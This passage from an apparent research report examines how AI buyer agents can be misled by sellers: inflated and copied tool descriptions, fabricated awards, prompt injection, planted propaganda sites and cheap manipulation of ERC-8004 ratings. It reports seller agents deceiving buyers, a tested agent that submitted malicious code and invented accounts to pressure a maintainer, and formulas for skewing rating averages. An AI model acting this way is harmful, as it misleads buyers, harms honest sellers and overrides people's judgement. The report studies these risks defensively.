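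The same model could behave in both ways, just as people choose friends and plumbers differently. The social network prompt cast the model as a person making friends, while the prompt for the work tasks gave it a job to fill. An owner who wants an agent to screen on values should probably say so and specify which values matter for the deal.

### The missing experiment

Searches of research preprints from mid-2025 onwards found no experiment in which agents choose partners by their values while some candidates can fake those values. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) comes closest. In it, one model judges whether to approve another that may be hiding misaligned aims, but it doesn't choose among rival partners. In the work by Sakamoto and colleagues, agents gave higher trust ratings to partners that shared their value, but no partner was faking its values.

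A proper test would give the host a stake in its partner's real values and let it choose among several candidates. Some candidates would have different values from the host, know what it was looking for, and be able to rewrite their profiles between rounds. Researchers could compare the share of chosen partners who really matched the host's values with the share among all candidates. They could also vary the reward for successful mimicry to see whether the host becomes more careful as the reward rises.

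## Seller agents that write their own tool descriptions

AI agents already choose some tool providers by how those providers describe their tools, and researchers can check the descriptions. Agents often get information by calling outside tools, such as a program that looks up prices on Amazon. They can find these tools in online directories, where each provider writes its own description. The agent reads the descriptions and calls one tool, whose provider gets the business.

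The descriptions cover what a tool can do, not what its provider values. But like the egg supplier's promise, they take little effort to write, and every provider wants the business whether or not its tool suits the task.

### How much wording alone can change a choice

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered language models pairs of tools that differed only in their descriptions. They added a sentence to one description, saying the tool was the most effective for its purpose and urging its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of test cases and the original in 10.5%. Calling a tool "actively maintained" worked about as well on GPT-4.1, but less well on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Because both tools worked the same way, a model lost nothing by choosing the edited one.

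Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, compared empty praise with information that a buyer could check. Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two tools for each task. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description, such as "world-class" and unnamed experts' endorsements, raised its share of choices by 43 or 44 percentage points. Adding a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised the tool's share of the smaller model's choices by 28 points, about as much as adding a single superlative.

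Praise sometimes also led models to choose tools that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low, such as a 5 MB limit for a task with a 300 MB file, praise raised the rate at which the smaller model chose it from 16% to 51%. When a tool didn't cover the right region or language, neither model ever chose it, however much praise its description contained.

Each provider therefore gains by adding praise, whatever the others do. But if all of them add it, their shares go back to where they started.

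Truthful rewording can also increase sales. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tested this in a simulated shop called ACES, where AI agents chose among eight products of the same kind. The researchers gave one seller's AI agent the product's features and the sales figures for all eight, and asked it to improve the product's title without inventing features. They repeated the same 200 purchases with the new title. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points when the buyer was Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 points when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points when it was GPT-4.1.

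Results varied widely around those averages. Three quarters of the combinations of product type and buyer showed no detectable change. But a desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after the seller's agent added the word "large" to its title and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front. The same title gained about 5 points with Claude, and its effect on Gemini was too small to distinguish from chance. Only one seller changed its title, and only once, so its rivals could not respond.

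### Ten tools competing for the same questions

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let every seller respond over repeated rounds and used real tools with different capabilities. They took ten popular tools for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data from Apify, an online store. The Amazon tools were all described as sources of Amazon data, but two collected product pages, others collected search results, bestseller lists or reviews, and one was a database of sellers' contact details.

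Before the market opened, the researchers ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 pieces of information, such as price or bestseller rank, it returned for each. This gave 360 questions per platform and showed which tools could answer each one. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four of the tools could answer none. A buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time, and one that always chose the best tool for the question would succeed 98% of the time.

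The buyer agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, and Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, a buyer saw the ten descriptions in a new random order and called one tool. It saw no vendor names, ratings or usage counts and had no memory of earlier questions.

Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description, in at most 300 characters, before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw the vendor's original description, one real output from its own tool, its rivals' current descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the last round. Its prompted objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and the prompt did not mention honesty or exaggeration.

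The researchers tested five models as sellers, and all ten sellers in a market ran on the same model. They tested each seller model on two platforms with two buyers, for a total of 20 markets.

### Dishonest claims and inaccurate ones

A seller can make a false claim in good faith. Suppose a tool returns a bestseller rank for only 5 of the 30 products, but the one output its seller saw included a rank. If the seller advertises that the tool returns bestseller ranks, the claim is false even though the seller's evidence supported it.

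Tang and colleagues therefore used two measures. A claim is *unsupported* if the advertised information is missing from the output the seller saw, which they treat as a measure of honesty. A field (one of the 12 pieces of information) is *overclaimed* if the tool returns it for fewer than half of the products or accounts, which measures accuracy.

One sample output is weak evidence of dishonesty. A seller might reasonably trust the vendor's original description more than a single example, and the vendors' Amazon descriptions contained an average of 0.5 unsupported claims. Two tools never produced a usable output, so their sellers saw an empty record or an error message. The measure is more useful for comparing models that had the same evidence than for judging a particular claim.

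### Four models that exaggerated a little and one that copied

Under all five models, sellers came to claim more than the vendors had, including information that their tools usually failed to return. Tang and colleagues call this growth *toolflation*. The table compares the vendors' original descriptions with those from the last five rounds. Where it gives a range, results differed between the two buyer agents.

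| Who wrote the descriptions | Unsupported claims per Amazon description | Buyers' success on Amazon | Buyers' success on Instagram | Share of Amazon choices won by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 0.5 | 87–89% | 74–80% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 91–92% | 78–92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 83–93% | 89–92% | 49% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 89–94% | 90–93% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 87–90% | 75% | 21% |
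| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 29–31% | 40% | 11% |

Under the first four models, buyers' success rose in 11 of the 16 markets and never fell by more than seven points. The sellers mostly added information that their sample output contained, and often replaced vague promises such as "all fields" with a list. A buyer looking for a bestseller rank could then see which tools offered one.

The best tool still lost business in most of these markets. When DeepSeek wrote the descriptions, the best tool's share on Amazon fell from 63% to 21%, but buyers hardly suffered because they switched to other tools that could answer their questions. A market can therefore serve its buyers well while giving the best seller little reward. The best tool's share also depended on which agent was buying. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, the best tool won 90% of Claude Code's choices and only 8% of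 Codex's.

Gemini's sellers advertised information that their own sample output lacked, and they copied the wording of the best-selling tools. In one round, six of the ten Amazon descriptions opened with the same sentence. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart, so they chose the first one on the list for 61–79% of questions. The list order was random, so their choices were nearly random too, and success on Amazon fell almost to the 28% expected from blind guessing.

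The database of sellers' contact details shows how copying other tools' descriptions attracted buyers. The database could answer none of the questions, and Claude Code never chose it when its seller described it accurately. In the fourth round the seller began presenting it as a tool for product data. Buyers chose it 10 times that round and as many as 53 times in a later one. Twice the seller went back to describing a contact database, and both times buyers stopped choosing it until the seller copied the product tools again. Under the other four seller models, the tool's description was accurate at the end of the experiment, and no buyers were choosing it.

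If ten tools look identical, each can expect about 36 of the 360 choices in a round. The contact database got 40 and 35 choices in two of the later rounds, roughly an equal share. The best tool's share fell from 63% (about 227 choices) to 11% (about 40). As a group, the sellers gained nothing from the inflation because the total number of choices stayed the same.

### Whether restraint would last

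All the sellers had the same reason to inflate their claims. The theory of cheap talk predicts that they will make any claim that attracts buyers, until the claims carry no information. This prediction fits the results under Gemini but not those in the other 16 markets. Tang and colleagues argue that only the seller agents' restraint protected buyers in those 16, and they propose testing models as sellers before deployment. A tester would give a model accurate information about a product and a reason to exaggerate, then count the claims that the information contradicts.

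A seller model's restraint gives buyers only fragile protection, though, because the vendor chooses the model. The owner of the contact database would get no business with an honest agent and dozens of calls a round with one that copied its rivals. The owner could switch to the copying agent or write the false description itself. All the sellers in a market ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show how much harm one seller that inflated its description would do among nine restrained ones, or whether the nine would stay restrained after losing customers.

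Some evidence suggests that bad conduct spreads between competing agents. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li and Acquisti (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents running simulated vending businesses. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, although nobody had designed the simulation to provoke them. Receiving a misaligned email raised the odds of a misaligned reply by a factor of 1.65, and running low on stock had a similar effect. A seller that is honest among honest rivals might therefore behave differently in a mixed market.

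The experiment also put buyers at a disadvantage, because they could not remember which tools had failed or consult ratings. A real buyer agent might do either, and would then stop calling the contact database fairly soon. The researchers left out memory and ratings so that any change in the buyers' choices would come from the descriptions.

### Asking sellers to be accurate

In a shorter run on Amazon, Tang and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to the sellers' prompt to describe only what their tool actually returns. They also tried replacing the original objective with one stressing that the seller's revenue depended entirely on being selected.

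| Seller model | Prompt | Unsupported claims per description | Buyers' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Original | 3.9 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Asked for accuracy | 0.8 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Stressed revenue | 5.4 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 0.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asked for accuracy | 0.6 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stressed revenue | 0.5 | 92% |

One sentence in the prompt asking for accuracy was enough to keep the market informative, and with GPT-5.6 Sol the market stayed informative without it. But vendors write the prompts, and those with the weakest tools have the least reason to include that sentence.

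Such instructions also failed in another simulated market. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had merchant agents write product listings. Even when the agents were told to be honest, 63–80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. None of six wordings of the instruction solved the problem in every model.

The two results may be compatible. Yang and colleagues used older models and combined the honesty instruction with pressure to win sales or match a rival, whereas Tang and colleagues never combined their request for accuracy with the prompt about revenue. An instruction to be honest might work well if the vendor doesn't also give the agent a strong reason to ignore it.

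### Showing buyers what each tool returned

A store that hosts tools can record what they return. Tang and colleagues suggest publishing these records beside the descriptions, which would give buyers verifiable evidence to check against claims that any seller could make. A buyer could then see that the contact database had never returned a bestseller rank, even if its seller claimed it could.

Nobody has tested this remedy in the tool market, but Wang's experiments suggest how buyers might use the records. When tools' numerical limits appeared as separate entries instead of in a paragraph of praise, the smaller model chose a capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. Putting the praise back beside the entries reduced that to 75%. A store would therefore do better to hide sales text from the agent while it chooses than to just add a record beside it.

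Buyers' own defences were less reliable. A warning in the prompt that some tools came from commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five models Wang tested. A "Sponsored" label worked on four, but most still preferred the tool with the sales copy.

Records could also reveal inflation early. Within three rewrites, unsupported claims in all four of Gemini's markets passed the highest level seen under any other model. In one of those markets, buyers' success didn't fall substantially until the eleventh round. A store that compared descriptions with sample outputs would have had several rounds to act.

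### Claims that no test run can settle

A quick test run shows whether a tool returns a bestseller rank, but no similar test shows whether an egg supplier puts its hens' welfare first, because the supplier could treat them well just during a buyer's checks.

An agent that calls the contact database at least finds out that it got no answer. But if stated values became as uniform as Gemini's descriptions, the share of chosen suppliers that match could fall to the base rate without any household noticing.

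A seller agent's restraint would probably help less too. In the tool market, nearly every seller could check its claims against a real output. An agent writing an egg supplier's product page may have only the owner's assurance that the hens' welfare comes first, which it can repeat in good faith even if it's false. Even the restrained sellers in the tool market left in the claims from the vendors' original descriptions that the sample outputs contradicted.

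Yang and colleagues studied claims that a platform can't check, such as whether a product is organic. Their simulated platform sees only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers file by mistake. It ignores complaints up to a threshold slightly above the usual rate of mistakes, then lowers a seller's rating in proportion to the excess. The penalty is heavier for highly rated sellers because buyers check their claims less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that counted every complaint.

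The penalty cut dishonest sellers' sales, but by itself it barely changed how much they fabricated. They became more honest only when each fall in their rating was also followed by a note prompting them to reconsider what they had done. A real platform can't easily make a vendor's agent read such a note.

The rule also works only if misled customers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. Suppose 5% of customers complain by mistake and the platform ignores complaint rates up to 7.5%. If only one misled customer in 200 discovers how the hens live and complains, a supplier that lies to everyone has a complaint rate of about 5.5%, and the platform never penalises it. To catch that supplier, the platform would have to read the complaints instead of counting them, and notice the rare one that mentioned cages.

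A screening agent can make a value claim easier to check by breaking it into specific conditions. "Cares about hens" is as vague as "world-class", but an inspector could confirm whether a supplier uses cages. The two small models in Wang's main experiments never chose a tool that stated the wrong region or language, however much praise accompanied it, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a praised tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials in an earlier test. Some buyer agents might therefore apply specific conditions more reliably than they weigh general statements of concern. A supplier could still meet every condition and neglect its hens in ways the conditions don't cover.

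## Fabricated awards, articles and sites aimed at AI readers

A careful screening agent won't rely only on an egg supplier's own claims or on customer reviews, which the supplier may have bought. It will also look for outside confirmation, such as an animal welfare award or a farming magazine article. But a supplier can invent the award and publish the article on a site it secretly runs.

### A simulated market with invented awards

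In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market with AI agents on both sides. Each customer's agent wanted one to three dishes from a Mexican restaurant, or one to three services from a contractor, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating. The agent could search the listings, message businesses, receive offers and pay. The businesses' agents answered questions and made the offers. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement, and the customer's agent had to find the lowest-priced business that could meet them all. When a perfect search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

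The researchers then gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. One version of a restaurant's listing claimed that the Michelin Guide had featured the restaurant. Another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted a made-up fan, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two more used *prompt injection*, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent reading it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, usually averaging fewer than one of three possible payments to the manipulative business. However, Gemini's average reached 1.6 under the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often diverted all payments by GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The small models also paid more to businesses that invented awards or popularity.

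The models that resisted may not have checked whether the awards were real, and they had no outside register in which to look them up. An award didn't change what a meal was worth to the customer, so an agent did well to ignore it either way. A household that cares about hens, however, would want its agent to find genuine welfare awards. The experiment shows that some models can ignore irrelevant boasts, but not that they can tell a real award from an invented one.

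Every model accepted its first offer 60–100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which none of the fake awards swayed, took the first offer every time in some conditions. An agent that buys before a second offer arrives is unlikely to look for outside confirmation, so a mimic might gain more by answering quickly than by inventing an award.

When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, most models still contacted only a few. Customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

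Newer models have replaced all of these, and a search of research preprints found no rerun of the experiment on them. They may still be vulnerable, since praise that included endorsements from unnamed experts swayed GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini in Wang's tool experiments. A later simulated market, *Agent Bazaar* (2026), tested buyers against one party that runs several fake sellers. After training, a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, detected more than 87% of the fakes, but its purchase rate stayed below 13%, so it may have avoided many of them by refusing most sellers rather than by recognising fakes.

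### How much of the web AI writes

A mimic that wanted seemingly independent websites to confirm its claims used to need a writer, but an AI website builder can now produce a whole site from a short description.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or revised, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate is based on 5.1 million archived pages and corrects for the AI-text detector's errors, partly by checking how often it flags pages from before 2022.

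Other estimates differ because they count different things. In 2025 Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, reported that 74% of *new* pages included some AI content. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) counted only sites whose text is mostly machine-written. These made up 2.0% of the sites that first appeared in their archive in late 2022 and 20.9% of those that first appeared in early 2026. The true figure is probably higher, because their detector missed every test site they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

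These figures show how ordinary machine-written sites now look, but they don't measure deception, since a plumber who asks AI to describe a repair service hasn't invented anything. Visokay and colleagues also found that AI text was most common on the sites with the fewest important links from other sites, at 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected sites. The site that confirms a small egg supplier's claims would often be a poorly connected one, such as a local farming group's.

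Some owners run many such sites. He and Govindan found 18 sites about recipes, homes and similar topics that sent their advertising income to the same account. The 18 sites had more than 290,000 posts in total, and each site credited all its articles to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 sites looked alike and shared source code. They carried no advertisements but linked to sites that pay for links to improve their search rankings.

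Search engines and AI assistants pass some of this material on. Bing returned at least one mostly machine-written site in its top ten results for 44% of the 10,000 how-to questions that He and Govindan gave it in 2025. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16% of the cited sources whose text they could retrieve as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are probably underestimates, because the detector missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

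Assistants may favour such sources. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones with the same search rank.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence AI assistants through planted pages is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news outlets. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, believes the network mainly targets chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that nearly 300 sites in the network published 6.3 million articles in 2025 repeating 115 false claims, or about 55,000 articles per claim.

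Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had included in its count answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each one several times. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually without endorsing its claims.

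The citations came almost entirely from narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, rather than any lasting effect of the network's articles on the models. They acknowledge that someone can create a data void deliberately. A planted article can mislead a buyer's agent whether the model was trained on it or the agent found it through a search.

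Later tests gave a wide range of results. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, generated 6,000 questions from propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, then head of the Wagner mercenary group (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used questions on topics that pro-Kremlin sites covered and mainstream outlets largely ignored.

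| Test | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Pravda network claims, some widely debunked | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives | Under 10% |
| Marchl and colleagues | Ten recent pro-Kremlin claims, put to Claude only | 15% (3 of 20) |
| Demos | Claims by the fake human rights organisation | 16.6% |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | 70–71% |

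The rates aren't strictly comparable. GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning. When Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time, compared with 20% for Mistral Large. The Demos test included older models, and OpenAI replied that its one model in the test was already retired and had been available only to developers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about recent false narratives, but that some AI summaries in search results called for more caution.

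Still, much of the gap between 5% and 70% probably comes from what else the model could find. When thousands of journalists have covered a subject, planted pages compete with their articles. A small egg supplier's welfare award is usually a data void, because no one else has heard of it and so no one has debunked it. The GDI result may therefore be a better guide than the more reassuring averages to how a screening agent would treat such a supplier.

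### Anyone can add supporting voices

Companies as well as governments can plant material for AI readers. Some already sell *generative engine optimisation*, the practice of making content more likely to appear in AI answers. *AI Manipulation*, a page by Carl Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, counts more than 50 such companies and puts the market at about $1 billion in 2025. Much of this work is ordinary marketing, but according to Demos, some of it involves editing existing content on forums and Wikipedia, where an agent might look for an outside opinion.

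AI agents can also invent people who appear to support their requests. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm, and newer Claude models attacked less often. The test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so it doesn't show how often a deployed agent would do this. A seller's agent with the same ability could invent satisfied neighbours or an admiring inspector.

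### Why ten copies count as one

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the supplier matches than if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds of a match by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a farming site confirms the welfare claims of 60% of matching suppliers and 20% of mimics. The likelihood ratio of a confirmation is 0.6/0.2, or 3. With a base rate of 0.5, a confirmation raises the odds of a match from 1:1 to 3:1, or a probability of 0.75.

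Suppose the agent consults ten such sites and they all confirm the claim. If every site investigated separately, each confirmation multiplies the odds by 3, and the combined ratio is 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049. If nine of the sites copied the first, they would have confirmed whatever it said, so the ratio for all ten is still 3.

| What the agent finds | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a match |
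|---|---|---|
| One confirmation | 3 | 0.75 |
| Ten confirmations copied from one source | 3 | 0.75 |
| Three independent confirmations | 27 | 0.96 |
| Ten confirmations, with a 1% prior chance that all share a source | 6 | 0.86 |
| Ten independent confirmations | 59,049 | 0.99998 |

The 1% row shows that even a small chance of copying makes a large difference. Ten independent sites would all confirm a matching supplier's claim only about 0.6% of the time, because each misses 40% of such suppliers. So when all ten agree, a shared source is a fairly likely explanation, even if it seemed unlikely beforehand. Three confirmations that the agent has traced to separate investigations are stronger evidence than ten it hasn't traced.

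The shared source may also be the supplier itself. Suppose half of the mimics that can't get a genuine confirmation plant a false one. Then 60% of mimics have a confirmation, the same share as among matching suppliers, so the agent can't use a confirmation to distinguish the two groups.

Many copies of a report can even count against the supplier. Suppose mimics spread every planted report across ten sites, while only one genuine report in ten spreads that far. An agent will then find ten identical reports for 6% of matching suppliers and 42% of mimics. If it finds them, it should lower its estimate of the chance of a match from 0.5 to 0.125.

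Some models can detect that several reports come from the same source. GDI asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the Russian claim, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry, and that it couldn't find independent verification. When Mistral Large was asked the same question eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. A screening agent that relied on a single answer from such a model might accept or reject a supplier by chance.

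### Checking a source's owner and history

An agent can try to group pages by owner before counting them as separate confirmations. A study by He and Govindan did this using shared advertising accounts, affiliate codes and website software. Among sites with an identifiable advertising account or affiliate code, 12.2% shared it with another site in the sample. But these owners wanted advertising income and had little reason to hide the connection. A mimic that builds sites only to vouch for itself could leave out the advertisements.

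A site's age is weak evidence too, because owners can reuse old web addresses. About two thirds of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing had an archived page from before 2023. In 1997, CGS.org belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and the address later hosted articles on subjects from weather to tattoos.

A site's full history is more useful than its age alone. Among the machine-written sites with an older archived page, 19.5% had been almost empty or unused before ChatGPT's release, compared with 1.6% of other sites. A screening agent could look for such a period, or for a sudden change of subject, to learn whether someone had repurposed the site. This would not tell it whether the site's article about hens was true.

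Links from other sites can also mislead, because a site's critics may link to it too. Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that media coverage exposing the Pravda network might have pushed its sites up in search results, since search engines count links as a sign of importance.

Detecting AI text won't show whether a page is fabricated either because, as with reviews, honest people use AI and dishonest people can write without it. In a small test by He and Govindan, Pangram's detector classified all 1,320 pages correctly for about $100, or 8 cents a page. That is affordable for a large contract, but perhaps not for a small purchase.

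### Blocking bad sources

Developers can also exclude known propaganda sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites. This filtering doesn't protect a model that later searches the live web.

GDI tested a block on live searches by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar in both conditions (10 and 13 of 34), but the sample was too small to show a difference. Claude may have found the same claims on sites that weren't on the list.

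A screening agent that relies on a list of bad sites can also miss new ones. Researchers had spent years identifying the sites on the GDI list, but a mimic can set up a new site for each supplier it wants to promote.

### Asking the source that is supposed to have confirmed it

A *provenance record* is a signed history attached to a file, showing who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. It could show that a farming magazine published an article that a supplier displays on its site, but not that the magazine checked the supplier's barns. A mimic can also sign its own fabrications, so the record is useful only if the agent already has a reason to trust the signer.

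An agent can often check a claim with its supposed source. Marchl and colleagues asked Claude about a claim that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers deserting in France. *Le Point* had published no such report, and the claim came from a fake video with the magazine's logo. Claude cited a Pravda site as confirmation, apparently without checking the magazine's own website. A screening agent could make the same mistake by accepting an article about a welfare award without checking with the organisation that gives it.

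A register is most useful if the counterparty can't edit it. For example, a restaurant that falsely claims a Michelin listing in its own description can't add itself to the guide. The agent also has to find the register independently, because a supplier that invents an award can link to an imitation of the awarding body's site. None of the market experiments gave agents a register to consult, so the experiments don't show how often agents would use one or how many fakes it would expose.

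The value of an entry still depends on how carefully the register's owner checks applicants, as the TRUSTe seal showed. Suppose an animal-welfare body lists 70% of matching suppliers and 10% of mimics. An entry then has a likelihood ratio of 7 and raises the chance of a match from 0.5 to 0.875, more than any number of copies of the farming site's article could. But an unlisted supplier's chance of matching falls to 0.25, below the 0.6 the household needs. If the household's agent can't get other evidence, it should refuse every unlisted supplier, including the 30% of matching suppliers that aren't on the register.

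## The ERC-8004 registry of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording AI agents' identities and ratings on a *blockchain*, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and from which nobody can delete an entry. A public register based on the standard has existed since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent for a small network fee, without any organisation's approval, and almost anyone can rate it.

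De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004* for agents from different organisations that have no reason yet to trust each other. They built their first draft on Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol that lets agents find and message each other. Under A2A, an agent advertises its skills in an *Agent Card*, a file that its operator writes and publishes.

ERC-8004 has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a registration file. In that file, the owner enters a name, a description and the addresses where the agent can be reached, which can include its Agent Card. The reputation registry stores ratings from people and other agents. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating a job to confirm the result. It was not yet running on the main networks in May 2026.

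Registration files and Agent Cards contain only what owners claim. An egg supplier could promise in either that it puts hens first. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, in a later draft, states that the registry can prove that a file belongs to a particular agent, but not that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The draft leaves those checks to ratings and validation, but there was no working validation registry, so only ratings were available.

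Anyone with an account can rate an agent, except its owner and operators. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), reviewers need no deposit and no minimum account age. They also don't have to show that they have ever used the agent. In earlier drafts, an agent had to authorise each reviewer. In the discussion thread *ERC-8004*, some developers argued for dropping this rule because it put off reviewers without stopping fake ones. They had a point, since a mimic would authorise its own fake customers. But without the rule, a rival can also post as many bad ratings as it likes.

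Some early ratings could have applied to any agent. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a score of 80 from the day after launch. The reviewer wrote that standardised agent interactions will change the industry, but didn't mention anything the agent did.

### What the registries held in May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026, and found 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. These figures include any service an owner declared, whether or not it worked.

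Many of the other registrations are probably harmless placeholders. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no link to a registration file. Some platforms register agents in bulk and hand them out to users.

The descriptions were often identical. Of 98,702 agents with a usable description, 49,187 shared one template, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". A screening agent could not use these descriptions to choose between them, just as buyers in the tool market could not choose between Gemini's copied descriptions.

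*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David), a separate analysis of Ethereum up to 9 June 2026, classed about 95% of agents as inactive and found that agents rarely rated each other. Some inactive-looking agents may have been busy, since agents do most of their work off the ledger. Registrations have kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 in blockchain-based AI markets by October 2026.

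The three reputation registries held about 155,000 ratings. A reviewer can attach a file with proof of payment or a link to a task, but 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all on BNB Smart Chain had neither. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment used by x402, a payment protocol for AI agents, and found that only 6.2% had. Reviewers who used a free service or paid in some other way would also fail this test, so some of the rest may still have dealt with the agents they rated.

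### How one rating moves an average

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and someone adds one more rating, v. The new average is (n × m + v) / (n + 1). To bring the average to a target t, that person only has to choose

**v = (n + 1) × t − n × m**

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. The registry would accept that rating because it allows values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸.

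Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents this trick, but an attacker can still add several ratings of 100. The number needed to reach the target is

**k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up**

An agent with two ratings averaging 86 needs one more rating of 100 to raise its average to 90, while an agent with 100 ratings averaging 86 needs 40 more. Few agents have 100 ratings, since the average rated agent had between 2 and 7, depending on the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues found that one rating of 100 was enough to bring the median agent to 90 on all three blockchains, and that five or fewer were enough for 68–88% of agents. The median cost of posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base, so 40 ratings on Base would cost about 11 cents.

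Lowering a good agent's average takes fewer ratings than raising a weaker agent's. An agent with 100 ratings averaging 85 needs 50 ratings of 100 to reach 90, but a rival can push an agent with 100 ratings averaging 95 below 90 with six zeros. If a screening agent insists on very high scores, rivals can therefore easily get it to reject honest suppliers.

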